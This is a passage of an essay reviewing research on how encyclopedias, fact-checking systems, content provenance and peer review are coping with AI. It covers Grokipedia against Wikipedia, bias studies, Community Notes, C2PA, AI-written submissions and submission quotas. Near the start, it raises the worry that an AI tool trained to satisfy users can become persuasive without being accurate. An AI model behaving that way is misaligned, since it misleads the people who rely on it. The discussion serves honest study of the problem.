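A proof checker works because the files contain everything needed to decide whether each step follows from the definitions and axioms. A historian who wants to know whether a minister gave an order depends on letters that may be forged or lost, and a news editor confirming that a bridge fell needs someone who saw it. Software can recalculate the averages in a medical trial report and flag impossible figures, but it can't determine from the report whether the patients existed. Formalizing any of these arguments in Lean could prove that the conclusion follows from the premises, but someone would still have to find out whether the premises were true.

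Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* makes a similar point about building the tools. AI agents have become good at coding partly because developers can easily see whether a program works, and forecasters also eventually find out whether they were right. On questions with no such test, developers may train a tool to satisfy its users and not notice when it becomes persuasive without being accurate. Forethought also worries that people will settle on an untrustworthy early tool and that better ones won't be able to displace it. Building a good misinformation tracker currently requires editorial judgement, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of, but automation would let anyone with enough computing power build one.

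Still, human curators in these fields spend much of their time comparing texts. A Wikipedia editor applying the verifiability rule opens a source and looks for the claim. A model can do the same, but it can't go and observe an event as a reporter can. The lack of a proof checker is therefore a much stronger objection to replacing reporters than to replacing the encyclopedia editors who rely on their reports.

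### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with the stated aim of correcting what Musk saw as political bias in Wikipedia. xAI's language model, Grok, writes and revises the articles and chooses their sources. Readers can suggest changes, but a model decides which to accept, according to *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026). Shortly after launch, Grokipedia had just under 900,000 articles, less than a sixth of the number on English Wikipedia.

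Hadad and colleagues traced nearly all of those articles to Wikipedia pages with the same title. They counted an article as copied if it carried the licence notice saying that xAI had adapted it from Wikipedia. They also used a statistical model to see which pages Grokipedia included and which ones Grok rewrote. Other things being equal, a page in the lowest band for views had a 0.5% chance of inclusion, compared with 83% for one in the highest band. Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with many references or recent editing disputes. In the articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, the two encyclopedias largely agreed on who did what to whom.

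Mehdizadeh and colleagues looked at a later version, from September 2026. They took 1,000 of the most heavily revised Wikipedia articles that had a proper Grokipedia counterpart and compared the two sites' sources.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per article | 10,201 | 11,785 |
| Average citations per article | 337 | 257 |
| Average citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |
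| Share of citations to news and journalism | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Share of citations to academic work | about 27% | about 10% |

Grokipedia relied more on other kinds of source instead. User-generated content, such as forum comments and personal blogs, made up 4.9 times as large a share of its citations as of Wikipedia's, and NGOs and think tanks made up 2.7 times as large a share. The gap in academic sources was widest in history and society, where they made up 36% of citations in an average Wikipedia article and 14% in an average Grokipedia article. The two were much alike on many subjects, including Switzerland and tropical cyclones, and differed most on subjects such as the Holocaust and the American Revolutionary War.

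These numbers don't show which encyclopedia is more accurate. A census may be better evidence for a city's population than a newspaper, and Mehdizadeh and colleagues did not test whether the sources supported the claims. They also chose articles that Wikipedia's volunteers had worked on unusually hard, so the results may not hold for obscure articles. They mention Triedman and Mantzarlis's finding that Grokipedia cites more sources that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally unreliable". This is more worrying, but Musk's complaint was that those editors are biased, so their ratings can't settle which encyclopedia has better sources. Researchers would do better to draw random claims from both encyclopedias, hide where each came from, and have people check them against the cited sources.

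The obvious objection is that Grokipedia depends on Wikipedia, which it is supposed to replace. At launch it plainly did. Rewriting a Wikipedia article while keeping its account of events does not independently check that account, and an error in the original could easily survive. Defenders can reply that newer versions appear to rely less directly on Wikipedia's text. Wikipedia's early volunteers also copied many articles from the 1911 Britannica, and few people now think this disqualifies Wikipedia.

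The reply works reasonably well for encyclopedia writing, but not for the reporting and research that encyclopedias rely on, since about two-fifths of Grokipedia's citations still go to news and academic sources. It is also uncertain how much Grok depends on Wikipedia's volunteers, because xAI hasn't disclosed what it trained the model on. A good test would be to compare articles about events that Grokipedia covered before Wikipedia did, when Grok had no Wikipedia article to work from.

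So far, Grokipedia seems to have given Wikipedia's editors more to do. Leung and Strumpf followed 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that those with a Grokipedia counterpart later attracted more readers and human edits. Editing rose most for the biographies that differed most from their Grokipedia counterparts.

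## The case against relying on any single institution

Defenders of human curation and advocates of machine checking disagree about who should produce the authoritative version of a subject, while a third group thinks it is a mistake to have only one. An encyclopedia with one article per topic must settle on one title, one opening sentence and one view of which sources to accept, and everyone who relies on it inherits those choices. Conservatives are the loudest critics, but not the only ones. The Wikipedian's *The Top Ten Wikipedia Stories of 2025* (2025) recounts a long dispute over renaming "Allegations of genocide" to "Gaza genocide", in which Jimmy Wales called the article's framing "particularly egregious".

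### Sanger's Nine Theses and the source list

Larry Sanger led Wikipedia for its first 14 months and has spent much of the time since criticising it. His *Nine Theses* (2025) are partly about how Wikipedia makes decisions. He thinks the community is far too large for real consensus, so senior editors declare what the consensus is. He wants Wikipedia to drop the word "consensus", repeal "Ignore all rules" (which he wrote as a joke), make indefinite blocks rare, let the public rate articles, and elect a legislature. He also wants the most powerful editors to use their real names, which by his count only 14.5% do.

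The other three theses are about neutrality. Sanger would allow competing articles on a topic, abolish the list that rates sources, and stop articles from taking sides on divisive questions, even where one side dominates universities and the press. He calls Wikipedia's outlook GASP, for "globalist, academic, secular, and progressive". One of his examples is the article "Yahweh", about an ancient Semitic god of weather and war. When people want to add the Jewish or Christian view, editors send them to other articles. Editors can fairly say that ancient history and theology are different subjects, but someone still had to decide which subject got the title "Yahweh".

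Wikipedia's table of "perennial sources", where editors have recorded their verdicts on frequently disputed publications since 2018, has drawn the most anger. MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of a conservative media watchdog, complains that editors mark down the Daily Wire and the New York Post but approve MSNBC, Mother Jones, CNN and the New York Times. It quotes Sanger's argument that if the only people defending Tucker Carlson do so in disallowed outlets, the article about him will omit the defence and editors will call it neutral. In *Abolish source blacklists*, Sanger adds that Wikipedia omitted or dismissed stories such as Hunter Biden's laptop for years because disfavoured outlets had reported them. Ashley Rindsberg's *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda* (2024) calls Wikipedia "a wrapper for mainstream media reporting".

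This is the critics' best argument, and it would hold even if the editors had no political bias, because one bad rating affects every article that might have used the source. But it doesn't show that the ratings are wrong. A list that favours one side's outlets is unfair only if the other side's outlets are about as accurate, and Sanger doesn't measure their accuracy. Wikipedia's *Perennial sources list* says the ratings are not meant as a ban, but Sanger replies that editors treat them as one.

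In June 2026 Wikipedia editors banned Sanger indefinitely after he told his 91,000 followers on X about a debate over his proposed "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'*. The editors saw this as an attempt to sway the discussion with outsiders, while Sanger says he was bringing in the people Wikipedia lacks. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* argues that the existing rules already allow balanced articles on controversial topics, given enough research and patience. That may be true, but it does little to reassure people who have left because they expect to lose every argument.

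### Measuring political bias

In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, Rozado (2024) used a language model to label the sentiment of sampled Wikipedia paragraphs that mentioned any of 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly names of public figures and organisations. The report was written for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Right-of-centre figures appeared in somewhat more negative contexts than left-of-centre ones, a tendency Rozado calls mild to moderate. The tendency appeared for US presidents, members of Congress and journalists, but not for British MPs or US think tanks. But a fair paragraph about a scandal still reads negatively, so the method can't distinguish biased editing from one side having more bad news to report. Bayer (2024) answered "Perhaps" to the title's question in a review of the same name for Wikipedia's own newsletter.

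*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four language models to rate articles on 1,394 politicians from around the world, on a five-point scale from strongly biased against to strongly biased in favour. The models rated 29.7% of Wikipedia's articles and 39% of Grokipedia's as biased. They rated Wikipedia's articles as slightly more favourable to politicians from parties that support LGBT equality and immigration. Ratings were about 0.08 of a point higher for politicians whose party was one standard deviation more supportive of LGBT equality. The largest effect on Grokipedia, in favour of the economic right, was 0.22. DeepSeek rated 87% of articles neutral and Claude 25%, and the study did not compare the models' ratings with those of human readers.

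In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) used a text classifier to estimate whether each sentence's author supported conservatives or liberals. Among 1,022 US politicians with voting records in Congress, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative their biography seemed on both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, but the slope was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. The classifier can't distinguish describing a position from endorsing it, which may explain much of Wikipedia's slope but less easily explains why Grokipedia's is twice as steep. This difference suggests that replacing Wikipedia's volunteer editors with a model changes the bias without removing it.

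On this evidence, Wikipedia has a modest liberal tilt in its coverage of politicians, mainly American ones. Averages could easily hide much larger problems in a few bitterly disputed articles, and readers can't count on those articles becoming more neutral over time. Greenstein and Zhu's older study of 70,000 articles on US politics, described in Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, found that coverage did become more neutral, but mostly because newer articles offset the older ones, with revision contributing only slightly.

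### Gaps in geography, language and gender

Other critics are more concerned with whom Wikipedia leaves out than with how it describes politicians. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, audited the entries for all 6.5 million people in Wikidata, the database of machine-readable facts behind Wikipedia. Women were 28.7% of those with a recorded gender. Western Europe and North America, with 14% of the world's population, accounted for about 53% of recorded citizenships. About 88% of entries had a short description in English, compared with 8.4% in Hindi and 1.8% in Swahili.

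The language figures are the strongest evidence. The citizenship figures cover only the 38% of people for whom Wikidata records a citizenship, and they compare a database that includes many people who have died with today's population. The best-known figure on gender also lacks a good baseline. Women had 20.38% of English Wikipedia's 2.1 million biographies in June 2026, according to Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red, a volunteer group that writes missing biographies of women. The share was 15.5% when the project began in 2015, according to Smith's *Celebrating a Milestone*. Nobody knows what the share would be if editors treated everyone alike, because past societies kept most women out of the positions that make people notable.

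Comparing similar people avoids this problem. Research reviewed by Hill and Shaw found a bias against women in such comparisons, and Fortune (2021) reported Francesca Tripodi's finding that editors nominated women's biographies for deletion more often than men's. But by 2026, according to Dolan (2026), female biology professors at top US universities were more likely than their male colleagues to have a Wikipedia article. So a single institution can close a gap when volunteers organise to do it and published sources exist. But where newspapers and universities have written little, Wikipedia's verifiability rule keeps the gap open even if editors want to close it.

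Wikipedia's language editions offer a partial test of what independent institutions would do, because different communities largely write them separately. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (Chen, 2026) compared the opening sections of 2,799 articles on 150 concepts in 20 languages. Software called an encoder turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. Because encoders handle some language pairs much better than others, Chen used 30 of the concepts, such as chemical elements and colours, as a baseline. For each language pair, Chen subtracted the average distance between the lists for these concepts from the distance for the other concepts.

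The editions diverged most on religion and least on science with all three encoders Chen tried. They varied a great deal on "sacrifice" and "censorship" and very little on "evolution" and "democracy". But religion was significantly above the baseline with only one encoder, and Chen didn't check the distances against human judgements. A large distance could mean that two editions disagree or just that they emphasise different things. The ranking is still useful to both sides of the argument, because it suggests that separate communities arrive at similar accounts of settled science and that someone who reads only one edition on religion or censorship may miss a good deal.

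### Community Notes

Pluralists need some way to combine judgements without appointing a referee. The largest attempt is Community Notes, the corrections on X that need support from people who usually disagree. Volunteers write the notes and rate each other's. Suppose seven left-leaning and three right-leaning people rate two notes:

| | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Share of all raters | Average of the two groups' shares |
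|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 70% | 50% |
| Note B | 5 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 70% | 69% |

A simple vote would treat the notes as equals, even though B has support from both sides. The real system models each rating as the sum of an overall average, how generously the rater tends to rate, the note's helpfulness, and the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint. It estimates all of these from the pattern of ratings, without raters having to state their politics. It attributes as much as it can to viewpoint and shows a note only if the remaining helpfulness is high enough.

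Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch* (the original name of Community Notes), found that people who saw notes chosen for cross-party agreement were less likely to reshare the posts. The main weakness is that the vast majority of notes never appear, as Columbia Journalism Review found when it looked at almost two million of them. It also found that users organised on Telegram to get published notes taken down, and that notes on divisive subjects often waited a long time for agreement. Those are the subjects where a correction might do the most good. Notes that win cross-party agreement can also be wrong, since both sides can share a mistake.

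### Signed provenance

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, takes a narrower approach. Under its standard, a camera or editing program attaches to a file a signed record of what made it and when. The record includes a hash of the contents, which no longer matches if someone changes the file without recording the change. An editing program that follows the standard adds a new signed record that links to the old one. A reader can then follow the file's history without trusting whoever posted it.

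The record doesn't show whether the picture is true, and a signed photograph of a staged event will still pass verification. The record is also easy to remove. Many platforms strip it when people upload a file, so a missing record doesn't prove that a file is real or fake. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it wasn't real. Signing keys can fail too, much as DigiNotar's did. In 2025 Nikon revoked certificates for one of its cameras after a user got the camera to sign an image it hadn't taken.

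### Competing encyclopedias

Sanger's remedy, set out in *Enable competing articles*, is to let Wikipedia publish rival articles side by side. Each author would declare a "framework" stating the intended audience, the acceptable sources and the range of respectable opinion. A new article would start as a hidden draft and become public once it met criteria such as differing by at least 25% from existing articles and earning a minimum rating from a varied group of readers. Ratings would largely determine the order in which readers saw the competing versions, with an open-source language model used until there were enough ratings. If Wikipedia refuses, Sanger would have it join the Encyclosphere, his network of about 65 encyclopedias.

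Readers can allow for a declared bias more easily than a hidden one. But one of Sanger's sample frameworks is a Chinese one based on official state publications, under which liberal democratic criticism would count as foreign. A government wouldn't need to capture an article written under that framework, because the article would already follow the official line. In his "strict neutrality" article on global warming, activists and sceptics would get roughly equal attention, which misleads readers if the evidence strongly favours one side.

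Competing articles would also take more labour. Wikipedia originally allowed only one article per topic because it had too few writers for more. Sanger expects a more open site to attract tens or hundreds of times as many, but offers no evidence. Competing articles would separate people who may do better work together. Hill and Shaw describe research in which articles on contentious topics tended to improve when their editors were more politically polarised. Tools that compare existing versions seem to offer some of the same benefit with less work. *WikiGap* (2025), for example, shows readers of English Wikipedia what other language editions contain.

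### Whether people would still share a reference

One objection to having many trust anchors is that people will each pick the one they already agree with. Courts, schools and voters need some facts in common, and a doctor checking a dose needs an answer that doesn't depend on which encyclopedia they read.

Pluralists can reply that people would still share the claims that hold up when references are compared. If encyclopedias with different editors and sources give the same dose for a drug, that is better evidence than a single encyclopedia's entry, and where they differ, readers learn that the question is open. Community Notes produces one public note rather than one for each camp. Keith Coleman, who helped create it, told Asterisk in *The Making of Community Notes* that the aim on polarising topics such as COVID was to find notes considered helpful "even by people who normally disagree".

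The reply is convincing when the anchors are independent and people compare them. Otherwise, having several anchors can make things worse. Browsers trusted many certificate authorities in 2011, and any one of them could vouch for google.com, so the attacker needed to compromise only the weakest. Ten encyclopedias that rely on the same wire report amount to one source. And most readers won't open a second article, so much depends on the search engine or chatbot that picks the first.

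### Where the three views part

Defenders of institutions, advocates of machine checking, and pluralists disagree on four points. Defenders think people can keep pace if software helps them decide what to look at, advocates of machine checking think models must do most of the work, and pluralists would spread it over many groups, accepting some duplication and delay. Someone has to pay for librarians and editors, for computing, or for several institutions doing the same work, and volunteers have limited time under any of these plans. To resist capture, defenders rely on public rules and accountable people, advocates of machine checking on checks that anyone can repeat, and pluralists on having no single institution worth seizing. Defenders would use curated material as ground truth for training and testing AI, and even automated checkers need something to check against, but pluralists doubt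 that one collection should supply the right answers on subjects where careful people disagree.

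## Can peer review keep pace with cheap manuscripts?

Journals are a good place to test whether people can keep up with the growing volume of text. Editors record what happens to every manuscript they receive, and universities give researchers strong reasons to submit as many as they can.

Elsevier, the largest scientific publisher, received about 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, according to company reports that Achim (2026) cites in *The Verification Bottleneck*. Springer Nature's submissions rose by more than 30% in 2025, to 3.1 million. By comparison, the number of published papers grew by about 4–6% a year for much of the twentieth century. The submission totals overstate the number of new papers, because a paper that two journals reject and a third accepts counts three times, but editors still have to handle each submission.

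Editors now reject more papers without sending them to referees. Dahl, who manages ScholarOne, a submission system that many journals use, reports that these desk rejections rose 72% between 2022 and 2025, while decisions of all kinds rose 43%. Editors issued 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025, which implies that acceptances rose by only about 17%. Growth has since sped up, and journals on the system received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Small journals have the fewest people to screen submissions, and those that had received fewer than 15 in the earlier quarter received 81% more. Part of that increase is probably a statistical artefact, since a small journal that has just had a slow quarter will usually have a busier one later.

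Referees were getting harder to recruit before most of this happened. Achim cites industry data in which researchers accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024, while the number of invitations more than doubled. By those figures, researchers agreed to at least as many reviews as before, but editors had to send about twice as many invitations to get each one.

### What happened at one journal

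In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), who edit the management journal *Organization Science*, analysed all 6,957 papers submitted to the journal between January 2021 and February 2026, along with 10,389 referee reports. They used the AI detector Pangram to score each abstract and report from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated).

Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. Gartenberg and colleagues describe the earlier period as "before ChatGPT", but ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about halfway through it, so the increase since its release is probably larger.

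The number of papers with little or no AI writing fell, while the number of AI-assisted papers rose by more. This alone doesn't prove that AI caused the growth, because the same pattern would appear if authors switched to AI while submissions rose for some other reason. Business schools provide somewhat better evidence. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by how much they published in certain journals, including this one. Gartenberg and colleagues picked 48 schools that had responded by publishing more in those journals, and matched them with 48 that had similar records before 2005 but had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, the first group's AI-assisted submissions rose more than the second group's, but its other submissions did not. The effect was small, roughly one extra paper per school every ten months, and it shrank when the team left out mainland China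 and Hong Kong.

Lamar Pierce, the editor-in-chief, says in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* that he finds it hard to blame junior researchers for doing what their employers reward. He wants universities to judge scholars on their best few contributions, but adds that many public universities count publications to guard against biased judgements.

Abstracts also became harder to read. Their average Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for text with shorter words and sentences, hardly changed between 2013 and late 2022, but by January 2026 it was 1.28 standard deviations lower than in January 2021. Gartenberg and colleagues call this a decline in writing quality, which is a bit strong. By their own measures, AI-written abstracts used more jargon but were also more specific, with less passive voice and hedging.

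Editors were much less likely to want the heavily AI-written papers. This is how papers fared after ChatGPT's release:

| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers in the bottom row accounted for 10% of submissions but only 3% of invitations to revise. Editors may have been reacting to weak research or to the style itself, though Gartenberg and colleagues doubt that many editors recognised AI text at the time. When they compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer predicted desk rejection. This suggests that authors with weaker papers rely more on AI, and gives little support to the idea that AI makes good papers worse. The team points out that the journal gets too many poor papers either way.

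*Organization Science* kept pace by expanding from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, all volunteers. Some deputies now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, and Gartenberg and colleagues write that "the humans are getting tired." Few journals could recruit that many new editors a second time. Authors can also submit rejected papers elsewhere. About 2% of the rejected papers with scores above 70% have already appeared in other journals, none of them selective, and many more are probably still under review.

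Referees are using AI too, and more than 30% of recent reports at the journal show some sign of it. AI-assisted reports focused more on theory and less on data, even after adjusting for differences between papers and referees. That is a bad shift for reports meant to check whether findings are sound. Gartenberg and colleagues found no effect on editors' decisions, perhaps because editors ignored those reports and did more of the work themselves. The problem looks worse at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Naito notes in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) that an estimated 21% of the conference's 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated.

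### How far to trust the detector

Pangram divides a text into windows of about 400 words and scores each one. Its developers trained it to avoid false accusations, even if that meant missing some AI text. In an independent evaluation that Gartenberg and colleagues cite, it missed between 0.5% and 3.8% of texts from AI models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Those models are now well out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The journal's archive provides a good check on false alarms. Pangram scored nearly all the abstracts from before ChatGPT as human, including those from countries where English is not the main language.

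The trends are therefore believable, and if anything they understate the amount of AI text. When Gartenberg and colleagues ran 230 full manuscripts through Pangram, papers with high-scoring abstracts usually scored high throughout, but some with human-looking abstracts had a good deal of AI text in the body. Pangram also can't detect AI help with code or data analysis. The company gave the team research credits and technical support, but the archive check doesn't depend on its goodwill.

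A high score is harder to interpret. Gartenberg and colleagues used AI to outline their own article and improve its phrasing, then revised heavily, and Pangram scored the result at 8.8%. The score measures how much machine prose is left after editing. Papers that score as AI-written may therefore do badly partly because nobody revised them.

An editor also shouldn't reject a paper on its score alone. Pangram's false alarm rate of just under one in 1,000 doesn't affect a trend, but across the journal's 6,957 papers it could lead to false accusations against up to seven authors or teams. Gartenberg and colleagues oppose automatic rejection for this sort of reason, and because authors would learn to game it.

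### How reliable referees were before AI

Referees often disagreed long before AI could have been the cause. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, had two independent panels judge the same submissions. According to Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, the panels disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. A repeat in 2021, when the conference had five times as many submissions, gave the same rate. If two panels each accept a quarter of the papers and disagree about a quarter, each would reject half of what the other accepts.

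Much of that disagreement may be about which papers are interesting, and two panels can differ on that without either accepting an unsound paper. Experiments with planted errors are better evidence of the false acceptance rate. In a 1998 experiment, Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to referees for the medical journal BMJ. Those who replied mentioned two on average. If three referees each caught a random quarter of the errors, together they would catch about 58%. They would catch fewer if they tended to notice the same ones.

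Invented references are much easier to catch, since a referee only has to look them up. Naito cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two references that were probably invented. A fake reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong, and software could easily detect most of them. But if no author or referee looked up the sources, it is hard to be confident that anyone checked the parts of the paper that take real effort to check.

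### What happens when more of the submissions are bad

A journal can publish a much larger share of unsound papers without its referees getting any worse. Let b be the share of submissions that are unsound, f the share of unsound papers the journal accepts (its false acceptance rate), and t the share of sound papers it accepts. The unsound share of what it publishes is then:

bf / (bf + (1 − b)t)

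Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 200 are unsound. It accepts 10% of the unsound papers and 50% of the sound ones, so it publishes 20 unsound papers and 400 sound ones, and 4.8% of its output is unsound. Now suppose papers become easier to write and the journal receives another 1,000, all unsound, which raises the unsound share of submissions from 20% to 60%. At the same acceptance rates, it publishes 120 unsound papers and the same 400 sound ones. The unsound share of its output rises to 23%, which makes publication there a weaker reason to believe a finding.

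To get the unsound share back to 4.8%, the journal would have to cut its false acceptance rate from 10% to 1.7%. An editor who halves both acceptance rates publishes half as many papers without changing the unsound share, because f and t affect that share only through their ratio. Referees have to get better at telling sound papers from unsound ones while reading twice as many. If the extra work made them careless and the false acceptance rate doubled to 20%, the unsound share would reach 37.5%.

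These inputs are made up, and nobody has good estimates of them for a typical journal. *Organization Science* seems to have filtered out most heavily AI-written submissions, but its editors had help that a small journal won't get.

### Models of a reviewer shortage

Achim models peer review mathematically, assuming that referees choose how much to work and that editors make the best possible use of them. In the model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only a paper's scope, roughly how much it attempts. The editor decides how thoroughly referees should check papers of each scope, and referees volunteer more time when they expect their checking to establish something worth knowing.

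When ambitious papers take a lot of work to produce, weaker researchers find it hard to imitate stronger ones, so a paper's scope helps the editor tell them apart. As production gets easier, the editor has to demand more scope to deter imitators, and referees have to check all of it. Eventually this would take more time than any finite pool of referees could give. The editor then has to treat strong and weak researchers more alike, so referees spend a larger share of their effort on weak papers. They find the work less worthwhile and do less of it. Beyond some threshold, both the time referees give and the amount of verified knowledge stop growing and may fall, however well the editor chooses.

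Most of this happens because the editor can't observe quality directly. If the editor could, Achim finds, making papers easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge and might increase it. Better early screening therefore helps, as do faster checking and submission fees that depend on a paper's scope. Achim also assumes that the time needed to check a paper grows without limit as the paper becomes more ambitious. This is fair for history or medicine, but not for a mathematical proof in Lean, where the kernel does nearly all the checking. Mathematics may therefore be able to avoid a bottleneck that most other fields can't.

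The model has no numbers to show where the threshold lies. Editors at *Organization Science* could still pick out weak papers reasonably well, so either management research hasn't reached the threshold or editors can see more than a paper's scope.

Tang and colleagues ask whether authors might solve the problem themselves. In their model, each paper has a true quality, referees score it with a random error that grows with the number of papers under review, and the venue accepts the top 10%. Authors can choose to enter a lottery that rejects some papers at random before review. A weak paper has little chance of acceptance anyway, so its author risks little by entering, and referees score the remaining papers more accurately.

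Authors in the model care about getting published, the general quality of the literature, and what they lose if rejected. Tang and colleagues show that authors with papers below some cutoff will enter the lottery and the rest won't. Voluntary entry achieves more than 80% of the possible gain in quality if authors put only a tenth of the weight on their own publication and the rest on the literature, but almost none if they put nine-tenths on their own publication. Doubling referees' error lowers the average quality of accepted papers by 22%, and the best possible lottery more than makes up for that.

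That last result depends on an exponent, which Tang and colleagues set at 8, that controls how quickly referees' error shrinks as their load falls. At that value, removing a random 10% of papers cuts the error by 57%, which is very hard to believe. They find that reviews at ICLR became noisier as the conference grew. But the NeurIPS experiments they cite found no more disagreement with five times as many submissions, though NeurIPS had also recruited many more referees. The lottery also requires authors to recognise their weak papers. In a survey at a major computer science conference, the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance, when the real rate was about 25%. Authors who write dozens of papers to impress a promotion committee are also the least likely to volunteer. Tang and colleagues rightly offer the lottery as a thought experiment rather than a policy.

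Naito makes the simpler argument that if the work of reviewing grows by a fixed percentage each year while the number of referees grows by a fixed amount, the work must eventually outgrow the referees. With growth of 30% a year and no further recruitment, doubling the number of referees delays this by only 2.6 years. At Elsevier's recent growth rate of about 20%, the delay would be just under four years. Submissions can't grow this fast forever, and new authors can become referees too, but by this arithmetic, limiting submissions should work better over the next few years than simply recruiting more referees.

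### Rationing submissions

arXiv, the site where many scientists post papers before peer review or without it, began doing this on 1 October 2026. Volunteer moderators look over each paper before it appears. They and the staff had to deal with 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier, and with almost 9,000 support tickets. Each person may now submit two new papers a month and have no more than three in process at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what a reasonable rate is for authors who use AI.

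Several journals have introduced their own submission limits, which Lawford (2026) lists in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*. *The Accounting Review* allows each author eight first-round submissions in any 24 months. From January 2027 the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will allow three a year, of which no more than two may end in desk rejection. *California Management Review* already had caps, found them insufficient and added a submission fee in September 2026.

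Lawford argues that quotas make authors choose which papers to submit. Suppose the quality of each paper is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under a quota of two, an author with four papers would submit the best two, which average 0.70. An author with ten papers would submit two that average 0.86. The journal receives two papers either way, and it doesn't have to detect AI or judge anything in advance.

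This works only if authors can rank their own papers, and they seem to be decent at that even though they overrate all of them. At ICML, another machine-learning conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the referees' scores did. It also works only if authors have to leave some papers out. An arXiv user can still post 24 papers a year and can hold a weak one until the next month, so arXiv's limit will often delay papers without forcing authors to choose between them.

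A fee can do better than a quota if everyone minds paying it equally, because someone with an unusually good batch of papers can submit more of them. But people don't mind it equally. Suppose that in Lawford's model everyone has eight papers, half the authors mind the fee twice as much as the rest, and the journal sets the fee to receive an average of two papers per author. The half who mind more submit nothing, while the others submit an average of four each. The average quality of the submitted papers is 0.75, compared with 0.83 under a quota of two.

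The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has gone furthest in changing its rules. For 2027, it limits each author to five papers, names the authors, makes every submission public and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and referees may both use AI if they disclose it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* justifies the changes on the grounds that AI lets people solve important problems without understanding them. The committee also feared a surge in submissions like the one at ICLR, which received 60,000 for 2027, three times as many as the year before.

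Despite the limit, STOC's public list shows 1,665 papers, about twice the usual 800 and slightly above the top of the range the committee had thought reasonable to expect. There might have been more without the rules, but a cap of five probably never affected most authors. Even with one reader per paper, each of the 99 committee members would have almost 17 papers to read, and each paper needs several readers.

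The video is the more interesting rule because it tests whether authors can explain their own theorem, which a proof checker can't do. Making one takes an honest author about an afternoon per paper, and takes much longer for someone submitting papers they don't understand.

### Who is shut out

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now limits how much science enters the record each month to what human moderators can handle in their spare time. Researchers with good AI tools can get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi thinks this work is still human science if people choose the questions and judge the answers. The limit treats four good papers the same as four bad ones. But somebody has to look at each paper, and Avasthi concedes that the load on arXiv's volunteers is a hard problem.

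arXiv's submission limit is most restrictive for people who work alone. It applies to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors, so large collaborations can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out, but independent researchers can't. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which will hurt newcomers who don't yet know what arXiv accepts. The limit can also conflict with other institutions' rules. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to submit every paper to arXiv before the conference deadline, which was 2 November 2026. Someone working alone who finished five papers in October could have submitted only four in time, two in October and two in November, unless STOC granted an exception.

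Limits that count every listed author close that loophole but make students compete for their supervisor's allowance. A supervisor with five doctoral students will use up an allowance of three papers before all the students have had a turn, and the students need the publications more than the supervisor does.

Authors outside English-speaking countries may do worst. At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely at institutions in non-English-speaking countries were desk-rejected at a rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, after allowing for readability and AI use, and using AI didn't narrow the gap. The difference may reflect topics and methods as well as language. But if public administration journals show a similar pattern, a rule that stops authors after two desk rejections will stop these authors sooner than others.

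STOC's video raises a similar worry. The *Author Video Instructions* allow referees to reject a paper "solely due to the quality of the talk", though production quality doesn't count. A nervous speaker, or one with a speech impediment or limited English, could lose a place to someone with a weaker theorem. Referees will also see the authors' names, and a tired referee may well give a famous author the benefit of the doubt.

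Determined cheats have an easier time. Paper mills, which sell ready-made papers, can spread their output over hundreds of customers' names without any customer coming near the per-person limit.

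## Can volunteers keep an encyclopedia reliable?

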